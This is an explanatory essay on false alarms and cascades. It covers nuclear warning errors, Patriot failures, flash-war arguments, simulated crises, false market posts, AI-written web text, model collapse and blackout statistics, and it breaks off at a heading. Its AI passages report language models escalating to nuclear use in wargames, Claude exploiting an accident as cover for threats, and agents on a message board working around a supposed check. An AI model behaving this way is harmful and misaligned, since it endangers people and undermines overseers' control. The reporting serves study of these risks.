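NORAD constantly sent messages to other command posts to check that the lines worked. They had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip worth 46 cents began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. At about 2:26 a.m., SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*,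 a Senate report by Hart and Goldwater (1980), explains that NORAD's own staff saw no missiles and had no display of what their equipment was sending to everyone else.

NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. On 6 June the error recurred, and bomber crews started their engines again. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) says that programmers had already installed a change to catch a repeat, but that it did not identify the error immediately. The defence secretary told the president that the suspected chip had not failed again in tests. The chip is therefore only the probable cause, but the message format made the fault dangerous. NORAD later began checking the line with messages that contained no missile numbers.

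In the most famous episode from these alarms, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, received a call at 3 a.m. reporting 250 Soviet missiles, then another reporting 2,200. He was about to call the president when a third call cancelled the warning. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, and Kimball (2019) to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because that alarm began shortly before 3 a.m. and stray 2s would produce a number like 2,200.

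### What stopped the false alarms

In both American cases the satellites and radars had detected no missiles, and SAC received some of their data directly as well as through NORAD. Hart and Goldwater give two further reasons why officers dismissed the June warning within minutes: the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and they differed between command posts. The randomness of the fault therefore helped expose it. The simulated attack of 1979 presumably looked much more realistic, which made the independent sensors more important.

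Some of the response continued after the correction. On 3 June, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off because its crew was still following the alert procedure, although NORAD's commander had already confirmed there was no threat.

Between January 1979 and June 1980, according to the Senate report, officers held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Only four events led to the next stage, a threat assessment conference with more senior officials. Nobody had ever convened the final stage, which includes the president.

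The best-known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, says an investigation attributed the alarm to software that misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, checked the satellite's visual image, saw no launches and reported a false alarm. He also doubted that the United States would attack with so few missiles, and he knew the system was new and unreliable. Ground radar showed nothing unusual either, according to *Physics Today*.

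Podvig considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated", although popular accounts often credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Superiors would probably have recognised the alarm as false anyway, and at most they would have issued a preliminary command, which opens the channels for a launch order but launches nothing. After that command, Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. This history relies heavily on memoirs and interviews because hardly any documents are available.

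Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, is less reassured by the American record of false alarms. He argues that officers might have reacted more strongly if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. The lack of a disaster in a handful of alarms doesn't show whether he is right, because none of them happened under those conditions.

Distrust of the equipment also protected both sides, and better equipment could weaken that distrust. Suppose the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 each year. If a system gives two serious false alarms a year, about one warning in 2,000 is real. If engineers reduce false alarms to one a century, about one warning in 11 is real, so officers have much more reason to believe a warning. The improved system is still safer unless officers become more than 200 times as likely to act on each false alarm.

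### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery was supposed to intercept such missiles, but its radar searched the wrong part of the sky. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces this to a rounding error in the battery's clock.

The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer converted the count into seconds to predict where a missile would appear next. One tenth never ends in binary, just as one third never ends in decimal. The computer had room for only 24 binary digits and cut off the rest, which made each tenth about 0.000000095 seconds too short. After 100 hours the count had reached 3.6 million, so the total error was

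3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

A Scud travels hundreds of metres in that time. The table gives GAO's figures for the resulting shift in the radar's search area.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The last figure implies a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift would be about 575 metres. Either shift is well beyond the one reached after about 20 hours, when the system could already lose its target.

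The error grew in proportion to running time rather than compounding as it would under sensitive dependence, so anyone who had measured it once could have predicted it for any later hour. Israeli users measured it, and on 11 February the Army received their data, which showed a 20% shift after eight hours. Tracking failed at a 50% shift, which the system would reach after 20 hours at that rate. Army officials did not do this calculation because they assumed that nobody ran a Patriot for that long. The designers had expected it to operate for only a few hours at each location.

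The Army released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later it warned users about "very long run times" without specifying how long. Switching the system off and on would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours when the Scud arrived. The corrected software reached the battery the next day.

During the false nuclear warnings, officers saw alarming numbers on a screen and could compare them with other evidence. At Dhahran the failing system lost track of the missile, so its crew saw nothing to question. A second clock or a data recorder could have exposed the drift, but American commanders had decided against recorders because they feared that these might shut the system down.

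### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot made the opposite error during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile, and the Tornado had not responded to an electronic identification request. On 2 April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

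A British board of inquiry found that the crew responsible for the first shootdown had trained to recognise generic threats but not to identify false alarms. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, giving Patriot batteries millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. Even a very low error rate could therefore cause deaths.

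People made the final decision in 1983 and could have intervened in 2003. Petrov doubted a system with a poor record and had another source to check. The crew that shot down the Tornado had very little time and believed a missile was heading for them.

### The flash war argument

These errors arose within one side's forces, whereas in a "flash war" opposing automated systems would react to each other so quickly that a minor incident became a major conflict before anyone could intervene. Paul Scharre, who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, popularised the idea by comparing it to the 2010 Flash Crash. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites James Johnson's related argument that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence by shortening decision times and making the reasons for decisions harder to see.

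A conflict can escalate even if each response is only slightly stronger than the provocation. If each side's system answers with 1.2 times the force it has just observed, the force after 20 responses is 1.2^20, or about 38 times its original level. With a factor of 0.9, it falls to about an eighth. The factor determines whether the force grows, whatever the speed, but people have less time to change it in a faster exchange. Twenty responses take nearly three weeks at one a day, which leaves time for diplomacy, but only 20 seconds at one a second.

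Concern that one military alert could trigger another predates AI. After the false alarms of 1980, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and raise their own alert in response. A Pentagon official could not rule this out and said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do".

The comparison with markets is weakest on how such a spiral would end. During the Flash Crash, the futures exchange imposed a pause that every trader had to obey, and exchanges later cancelled some of the most absurd trades. Rival states have no shared authority that can halt both sides' weapons, and an explosion cannot be undone. They can agree on substitutes, such as the hotline between Washington and Moscow, whose arrangements the two governments updated in 1976. Norway changed how it announces rocket launches after a research rocket set off a Russian alarm in 1995. But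 a hotline is only as fast as the people using it, and advance notices help only with planned events.

Escalation in war also has limits that markets lack. A weapon can affect only what is within its reach and eventually runs out of ammunition, whereas a sale changes the price for every trader at once. Governments can also require human approval before a local clash spreads. A flash war therefore seems more plausible between drones or cyber weapons operating close together than between nuclear forces. No known war has started this way, and opposing military systems interact far less often than trading programs do, so there is little evidence for estimating the response factor.

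### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have studied escalation by asking language models to play national leaders. In an early experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models from the GPT-4 generation control invented countries. According to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, with sudden jumps that followed no reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

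Payne ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation. Each percentage is out of 14 appearances, with a model's games against its own copy counted twice.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
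|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level moves, which included threats and alerts as well as the use of nuclear weapons.

The games also included random accidents, in which the software replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Only the side whose choice was replaced knew that it was an accident. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way, after it had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. (Some of the paper's footnotes wrongly describe the all-out war as the model's own choice.) In one case, an accident also encouraged deliberate escalation, when Claude reasoned that its opponent would take an accidental move as part of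 a plan, which gave cover for further nuclear threats. Only three games had no accidents, too few to show how much accidents changed the outcomes.

Deadlines seemed to matter much more. On the game's escalation scale, where 1,000 is all-out war, GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a time limit. A tester who saw only the open-ended games would have considered the model cautious. The deadline games also used different scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole difference.

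Jensen and colleagues tested more models with a simpler method. They gave eight models thousands of variations of 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23% (Zhipu's GLM). Nuclear use alone made up less than 2% of each model's answers.

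Small changes often affected the advice. The researchers asked each model each question five times, shuffling the answer options each time and letting the model choose words partly at random. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Because the runs were not identical, this disagreement can't be attributed to rounding. Models recommended nuclear options 31% of the time when North Korea was named as the country receiving advice, compared with 10% for the United States, though some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

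Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers about escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

### What the simulations can show

The two studies give very different impressions of how readily models use nuclear weapons. Part of the gap arises because Payne counts whether a model used them at any point in a game, and games averaged about 16 turns. If a model had a 1.9% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn, independent of other turns, it would do so at least once in 26% of such games, which is still far below Payne's figure for Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games in Payne's study, while the slightly newer Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in the multiple-choice test. The results clearly depend heavily on the design of the exercise, and possibly on the version of the model.

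Payne's games always had a winner, whereas a real nuclear exchange can leave even the winner worse off. GPT-5.2 showed restraint in the open-ended games against the other models and lost all of them. The multiple-choice test left out common choices such as conditional negotiation. When researchers added "None of the above", the models picked it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. The test also had no human answers for comparison, but an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found the models more aggressive.

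Simulations can show that a model's advice varies with a deadline or a country's name, or when the same question is run again. Anyone who intends to use such a model should test for this. Simulations can't give the probability that a deployed system will recommend a nuclear strike, because a deployed system has its own instructions, documents and tools, and people decide what to do with its output. Newer models have also replaced most of those tested.

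### Military use and human judgement

Armed forces mainly use language models to summarise information, analyse intelligence and support planning. In 2025 NATO bought the Maven Smart System, which uses AI to help staff combine intelligence and identify targets. The Pentagon opened a chatbot service to its workforce the same year. Other automated systems, such as the Patriot air defence system, can select and fire at incoming missiles while an operator supervises.

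The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, reissued in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from its special senior review if an operator supervises them and they do not target people. The directive also requires weapons to stay within set limits of time and area and, if they cannot, to stop or ask an operator. Such limits could contain one side's part in a flash war, but they do not apply to the other side.

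All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. This restraint has a Soviet precedent. In the 1980s officials discussed a system that would order a launch automatically if the leadership had been destroyed, but Podvig says it never operated in that mode.

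A promise to keep humans in control of a decision does not ensure that the information they act on is accurate. People controlled the bombers throughout the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, but bad data still led them to start engines and launch aircraft. An AI summary of sensor reports could mislead people in a similar way, especially if it replaced the separate displays that officers used to catch the earlier errors.

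### How automation can reduce error and buy time

Automation can also correct human mistakes. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Members of the crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's computer correctly recorded that it was climbing. Software that flagged the contradiction might have saved the airliner.

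Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States could not detect missile attacks without computers, even though computers had caused the false alarms they investigated. Some of NORAD's repairs added automation, including a program that checked whether each outgoing message matched the data it was based on. Such automatic checks are well suited to errors like the drift at Dhahran, which a comparison with an accurate clock would have revealed.

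Technology has also lengthened warning times. Early American radars gave about 15 minutes' notice of missiles from the Soviet Union, and satellites later raised this to between 25 and 30 minutes. AI could leave more of that time for discussion. If software cuts the time officers need to evaluate a warning from ten minutes to two, leaders gain eight minutes, unless commanders respond by demanding a decision eight minutes sooner.

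A change in strategy can provide more time than faster analysis can. The Soviet plan to wait for actual explosions meant a false alarm alone was very unlikely to cause a launch. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has listed reliable data about a missile launch as a possible ground for using nuclear weapons. Podvig thinks Russia's basic procedures have probably not changed. But if Russia did act on a warning alone, an error in its software would matter far more than it did in 1983.

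## Small events in news, social media and AI-written text

During the false missile warnings, officers checked their screens against separate sensors. People choosing a song or reacting to a headline can often check their judgment only against what others are doing, and those others may be following the people around them too. A few early choices can then influence what many people do.

### One set of songs, eight audiences

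Measuring the role of chance in popularity requires repeating the same process from the same starting point. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, did this online with 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website for teenagers. Participants saw a list of 48 songs by unknown bands, listened to any they liked and could download them. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The experiment randomly assigned the rest to eight parallel "worlds", all starting with zero downloads, and also showed them how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

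Downloads were spread more unequally across songs in each of the eight worlds, where people could see earlier choices, than among people who could not see them. A song's share of downloads also varied more from world to world. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the most downloaded songs first. *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market* (2009) reports that in one world with 834 downloads, the top song had 81 and one song had none.

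Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among people who chose independently. Better songs still did better on average, the best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The winner in a single world would have looked like an obvious favourite afterwards, because so many people seemed to agree about it. We can see how much of that agreement was luck only by comparing that world with the other seven.

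### Why early choices count most

A simple model shows how luck builds up. Suppose two equally good songs have one download each, and every new listener picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. The first listener's choice raises one song's share from a half to two thirds. Once there are 1,000 downloads, split evenly, one more raises the share by only 0.05 percentage points. On average, a song's share stays where it is, so an early lead has no tendency to shrink. In Lorenz's weather model a disturbance grows whenever it happens, but in this model only early disturbances have much effect.

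Listeners with their own tastes weaken the effect, though perhaps very slowly. If 90% of listeners copy in this way and 10% choose by quality, the gap between a song's share of downloads and the share its quality would earn halves, on average, each time total downloads grow a thousandfold. If only half copy, it halves each time downloads quadruple.

*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, a reply to the music experiment, argues that a better option can recover from a bad start, because some people resist the crowd and their choices encourage others to do the same. Salganik and colleagues recruited thousands of people so that song popularity in each of their worlds would settle. But no world had more than 2,193 downloads, and a very slow correction would look much like a settled result.

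False popularity can also become real. For *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts showed new participants an inverted popularity ranking of songs, in an experiment with 12,207 people. Most songs moved towards their false position, although the market as a whole did not simply follow the inverted order. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) adds that the false counts reduced total downloads, so people seem to have noticed that the songs at the top were worse.

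The same paper mentions a laboratory study that found no effect of social influence, and an experiment by Hogg and Lerman in which an item's position, which a site's designers control, had twice the effect of social influence. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) shows that in a mathematical model of this market, ranking songs by quality makes the outcome entirely predictable, even though people still influence each other. Much of the amplification therefore comes from the ranking software rather than the crowd.

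### Three false signals that moved markets

Financial markets respond to false information quickly enough to time the effect in minutes.

| False signal | Market move | Duration | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked Associated Press post, 23 April 2013 | Dow Jones index down 1% | Fell for two minutes, then recovered | AP disclosed the hack within ten minutes |
| Pentagon explosion image, 22 May 2023 | S&P 500 down 0.3% | About ten minutes | Local authorities denied it within 20 minutes |
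| Tariff-pause headline, 7 April 2025 | S&P 500 up nearly 6% | Rose for ten minutes, then fell back | White House denial 22 minutes after the first known post |

In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The Dow dropped from 14,697 to 14,554, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013), and the S&P 500 briefly lost $136.5 billion in value, by a Reuters estimate cited by KQED. ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013) reports that Twitter suspended the account after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets. Prices had started to climb again well before the suspension, according to the Press Herald.

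Many people blamed trading programs that read the news. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, told Fortune (2013) that the first high-frequency traders reacted 15 seconds after the post. Most of their programs respond to data within milliseconds, so he thought people made the first trades and programs that follow the market then joined in. A Thomson Reuters executive also told The Trade that a human response was the more likely cause, but he ran the company's automated news feeds and had reason to defend them. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* is more cautious, because the event was so fast and the algorithms are secret.

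The Pentagon image first appeared on Facebook. It spread on Twitter through accounts that reach millions, including the Russian state network RT and the financial site ZeroHedge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023). The newspaper said this was possibly the first time an AI-generated image had moved the market, though the image's origin was unclear. Nick Waters of the investigative group Bellingcat noticed that a fence blended into the crowd barriers and that no witnesses had posted anything. Treasury bonds and gold rose briefly, as they tend to when investors are frightened (Jamaica Observer's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly sends jitters through stock market*). It is unclear how much of the selling was automatic.

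### The tariff rumour

The 2025 headline had a much larger effect and involved a loop that the other two cases lack. At about 8:30 a.m., a television host asked Kevin Hassett, an adviser to President Trump, whether the president would consider pausing his new tariffs for 90 days. Hassett replied only that the president would decide. According to *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied* (Czopek, 2025), share prices began to rise at 10:09, and two minutes later an account called Hammer Capital, with nearly 700 followers, posted that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China.

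At 10:13 an account called Walter Bloomberg, which had 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News, repeated the claim. Its owners had seen the headline elsewhere and thought it credible partly because the market was moving. CNBC's presenters then mentioned the claim on air to explain the rally, and Reuters published it based on CNBC's report. The rumour raised prices further after the earlier rise had made it seem more credible.

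The market gained about $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, according to data in Michigan Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market* (2025). Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) puts the whole swing, up and down, at 8% in about half an hour. CNBC's Washington correspondent reported the White House's denial at 10:33, which was fast for a newsroom but 15 minutes after that ten-minute period. Many investors use software that scans headlines for signals to buy or sell, according to a report carried by Axios, but nobody has shown how much of the buying was done by such software.

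Prices began moving before Hammer Capital posted, so its post was not the small event that started the movement. The account later said it had only repeated a headline that trading desks were sending out at 10:09. The source of that headline is still unknown.

The reaction may also have been rational. If a real pause would raise prices by 10% and traders think a report of one is 60% likely to be true, an immediate 6% rise is reasonable. Shares had been falling for days because of the tariffs, so a pause was the news that mattered most. Two days later, Trump did announce a 90-day delay for every country except China. The size of the move depended far more on the state of the market than on who had posted the claim. Similarly, a nudge changes a language model's next word only when two words are nearly tied.

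### A web that models read and write

Language models learn from web pages, search them when answering questions, and increasingly write them. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used software to detect AI-written text in a sample of 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026. Because such software makes mistakes, the study corrected its estimates using labelled examples and pages from before 2022, when hardly any AI text existed.

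By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was growing by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 points in the two years to January 2025. At that rate, half of all pages would contain such text by late 2029. The figures include pages that a person wrote and a model revised, and they don't measure whether the text is accurate.

AI-written text is also concentrated on sites that few links lead to. It appeared on 11.6% of pages on the most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages on the least central, such as those of hair salons and dog-walking services. The two least central groups accounted for nearly four fifths of the growth in AI text. People who follow links therefore probably see less of it than the overall figure suggests, but a developer that collects pages for training may take in all of it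 unless the pages are filtered.

### Model collapse and the reply

In 2024, many people feared that training on AI-written text would ruin future models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned a small model on encyclopedia articles, used its output to train the next model, and repeated the process. They called the resulting degradation model collapse. Later models kept some of what the first had learned, but they produced more of the first model's most typical text, along with errors the first model would never have made. For example, one early successor wrote that there was a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires.

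Rare material disappears first when models train on text written by earlier models. If a fact appears in one of every 1,000 passages and a model writes 1,000 passages to train its successor, the chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The successor then can't learn it or pass it on. Even if each model perfectly copies the frequencies in its training text, about 73% of such facts are lost after five generations and 84% after ten. Lost facts can return only if somebody adds fresh data.

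These experiments threw away most or all of the original text after each round. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of it, performance fell only slightly. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, went further and kept everything, since old web pages do not vanish when new ones appear. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous stories, errors on unseen text rose with every generation. When the output was an addition to the earlier stories, errors stayed level or fell. (Oddly, the "real" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.)

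They also proved a version of this result for simple linear models. If new data replaces old, each generation adds the same amount of error. If data accumulates, generation i adds at most 1/i² of that amount, because the new text is a shrinking part of the total. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. In an intermediate case, the dataset grows but contains only the latest model's output, and generation i adds 1/i of that amount. The table gives the total error as a multiple of the first generation's error.

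| Training data | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| New output replaces the old data | 10 | 100 |
| Only new output, but more of it each time | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Everything accumulates (upper limit) | 1.55 | 1.63 |

In an experiment with images of faces, accumulation greatly slowed the rise in errors but did not stop it, and details such as glasses still faded from the pictures.

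### The question in 2026

Much of the later disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment with images, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had increased, while another said the model had escaped collapse because the error had stopped growing. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that ordinary practice at AI companies avoids the most dramatic scenarios but that the loss of rare data is a real threat. Schaeffer also worked on the 2024 reply, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

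*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that models trained only on synthetic data inevitably collapse, and that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. But *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Both results can be true because a model can stop improving without getting worse.

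A total failure now looks avoidable, and models have kept improving while AI text spread across the web. The remaining difficulty is filtering out AI text. Developers can confidently keep text from before 2022, but for anything newer they have to rely on imperfect detectors or on knowing the source. Facts about recent events and small communities, which few pages cover, seem the most exposed.

The effect of synthetic text on a model depends on where the text comes from as well as how much of it there is. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from each other's output. A model can avoid collapse even if all its training data comes from another model, as long as that other model learns only from stable sources. It collapses if it learns, directly or through other models, from models that have no stable source. *Epistemic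 diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that variety among models also slows the narrowing of ideas.

### One page, many answers

A false claim can reach chatbots' users much faster through search than through training, because a chatbot that searches the web may repeat what a page says on the day the page appears. This happened on a small scale in July 2025, when Grok 4 looked up its own surname and found jokes about an earlier version's misconduct. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the sources that AI search engines cite, explains that this matters more than an ordinary search result because the user reads a single written answer instead of choosing among links. Low-quality AI text among the sources could make that answer worse.

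If several chatbots find the same false page, their answers are all wrong for the same reason, so asking a second chatbot doesn't protect the user. People may then publish those answers on new pages, which other chatbots find and treat as confirmation of the false claim.

Counting copies of a report as independent sources can make a claim seem much more likely than it is. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and a source is three times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. One report raises the chance to 25%, and five independent reports would raise it to 96%. But if four of the five are copies of the first, the chance should stay at 25%. Walter Bloomberg's owners made a similar mistake when they took the market's movement as separate support for the headline that may have caused it.

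Correcting the original page can fix the answers of every chatbot that searches again, but it does not remove the copies or anything models have already learned from them in training.

### Agents that read each other's posts

AI agents that post to one another can produce the same false agreement without any outside website. On the message board that OpenAI's agents set up in July 2026, hundreds of them worked on ways around a check that did not exist. Such posts change what the agents read but not their weights, so the effect should fade when the board disappears, unless the posts end up in a later model's training data.

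The music experiment suggests why such networks are hard to interpret. Salganik and colleagues could tell influence from shared preference because their participants had different tastes and a separate group chose without seeing anyone else's choices. Agents on one board may all be copies of the same model, and there may be no comparison group. In that case, a single run can't show whether the agents influenced each other, however many take part.

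### Why most false stories stay small

The three market episodes are famous because prices moved, and no comparable list exists of false posts that traders ignored. The episodes also depended more on a few very large accounts and news organisations than on long chains of people. Suppose every follower of an account sees its story, and each person who sees the story leads 0.5 others to see it on average. A story from an account with 700 followers then reaches 1,400 people in total, while one from an account with 850,000 reaches 1.7 million, although the reproduction number is the same in both cases and well below 1. Most false stories start small and never reach a large account, so few people see them. A check by the few editors who control large audiences can stop many of the rest.

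A message can also reach many people without persuading them. A trader may buy on a 60% chance that a report is true and sell ten minutes later, without ever believing it. The teenagers in the music experiment had no opinion of the bands beforehand, which made them unusually easy to influence. A single message usually has much less effect on settled views, such as a choice of political party.

Small effects can still decide close contests. A false story that makes one voter in 500 switch sides could reverse a vote that would otherwise split 50.1 to 49.9, but not one that would split 60 to 40.

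## How large a cascade could become

Most false stories reach few people, and most power-line failures cause no others. The risk therefore depends heavily on the rare cascades that keep spreading and how much larger they could be than the familiar ones. Blackouts are the best cascades to study, because American utilities have had to report large ones to the government for decades.

### Heavy tails in blackout records

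If blackout sizes followed a bell curve, as people's heights roughly do, nearly all blackouts would be close to the average. Instead, they have a heavy tail. Large blackouts are rarer than small ones but far more common than a bell curve would allow. Above some threshold m, the share of blackouts larger than x is roughly

(x/m)^(−α),

where α is the tail exponent. With α at 1, blackouts twice as large are half as common. A lower α means a heavier tail.

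*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart, 2020) analysed 1,341 American blackouts from 2002 to 2018. A power law with a tail exponent (α) of 1.31 fitted the 448 blackouts that affected more than about 140,000 customers. It implies that about 5% of these, or 22, affected over 1.4 million customers. If blackout sizes followed a bell curve with a mean and standard deviation of 140,000 customers, the chance of a blackout that large would be about 1 in 10^19.

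Other records give a wide range of exponents. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (Hartmann, Deng and colleagues, 2023) lists earlier results from several countries, and the table begins with three of them. Their exponents describe blackouts of about a given size, so the table subtracts 1 to match the formula above. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* (Weron and Simonsen) extends the North American record to 2002. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2025) studies five local utilities.

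| Records | Measure of size | α | Share of large events over ten times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 1984–1998 | Energy, power or customers | 0.3 to 1.0 | 50% to 10% |
| New Zealand | Energy | 0.6 | 25% |
| China | Energy | 0.8 | 16% |
| North America, 1984–2002 | Power | 1.0 | 10% |
| United States, 2002–2018 | Customers | 1.31 | 5% |
| Five American utilities | Cost to customers | 0.73 to 1.47 | 19% to 3% |

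Nesti and colleagues say that values below 1 come from fitting all the data instead of only the largest blackouts. That can't be the whole explanation, because Ahmad and Dobson used only the costliest 5% or 10% of events and still got values below 1 for three of their five utilities.

When α is 1, blackouts ten times as large are a tenth as common, so if harm is proportional to size, blackouts in each tenfold range of sizes do the same total harm. When α is below 1, the largest blackouts do most of the harm. *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2004) adds that indirect costs may grow faster than size, which would make the largest blackouts' share of the harm even greater.

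### Do grids drift towards a critical state?

Researchers disagree about why the tails are heavy. *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series* (Carreras, Newman and colleagues, 2004) suggests that a power grid behaves like a sandpile. Falling grains steepen the pile until some of the sand slides, which keeps the slope near the point where avalanches of any size can start. In a grid, demand grows by about 2% a year and uses up spare capacity, while engineers strengthen the parts that failed in the latest blackout. These opposing pressures may keep the grid near a critical state, where blackouts of any size can start.

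As evidence, they compared 427 North American blackouts with the avalanches in a simulated sandpile. The two had similar size distributions and a similar slight tendency for past events to influence later ones. Leaving out the blackouts caused by weather, about half the total, made little difference. However, a matching distribution is weak evidence for a mechanism, because other mechanisms can produce the same tail.

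Weron and Simonsen used the same database as Carreras and colleagues but disagreed with them. They found more long gaps between blackouts than the sandpile account predicts. They also found that about 30% of blackouts came in July and August, whereas Carreras and colleagues had found no seasonal pattern.

Nesti and colleagues explain the heavy tail of blackout sizes more simply, by the heavy tail of city sizes. For American cities α is 1.37, close to the figure for blackouts. When failed lines split a grid, the number of people without power depends mainly on the size of the largest city in the part that runs short of power. In simulations of the German grid, between 90% and 98% of blackouts involved only one split, depending on how heavily loaded the lines were. A blackout can therefore be very large without a long chain of failures.

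*Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues, 2020) reports other simulations in which blackouts are either very small or very large. If a real network behaved like that, people could learn little about its large failures from its record of small ones. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet fully explained the heavy tails.

The best way to reduce large blackouts depends on what causes them. If grids drift towards a critical state, preventing small blackouts could encourage companies to run closer to the limit, which would make large blackouts more likely, as Dobson and colleagues warn. If city sizes are the cause, stronger lines would reduce large blackouts only modestly, and Nesti and colleagues suggest local generation and storage instead.

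Both explanations have plausible counterparts in AI. A company that sees few failures may give its agents more work and less supervision until something goes wrong. And a fault in a chatbot with 500 million users is large even if it never spreads to another system.

### Why past averages mislead

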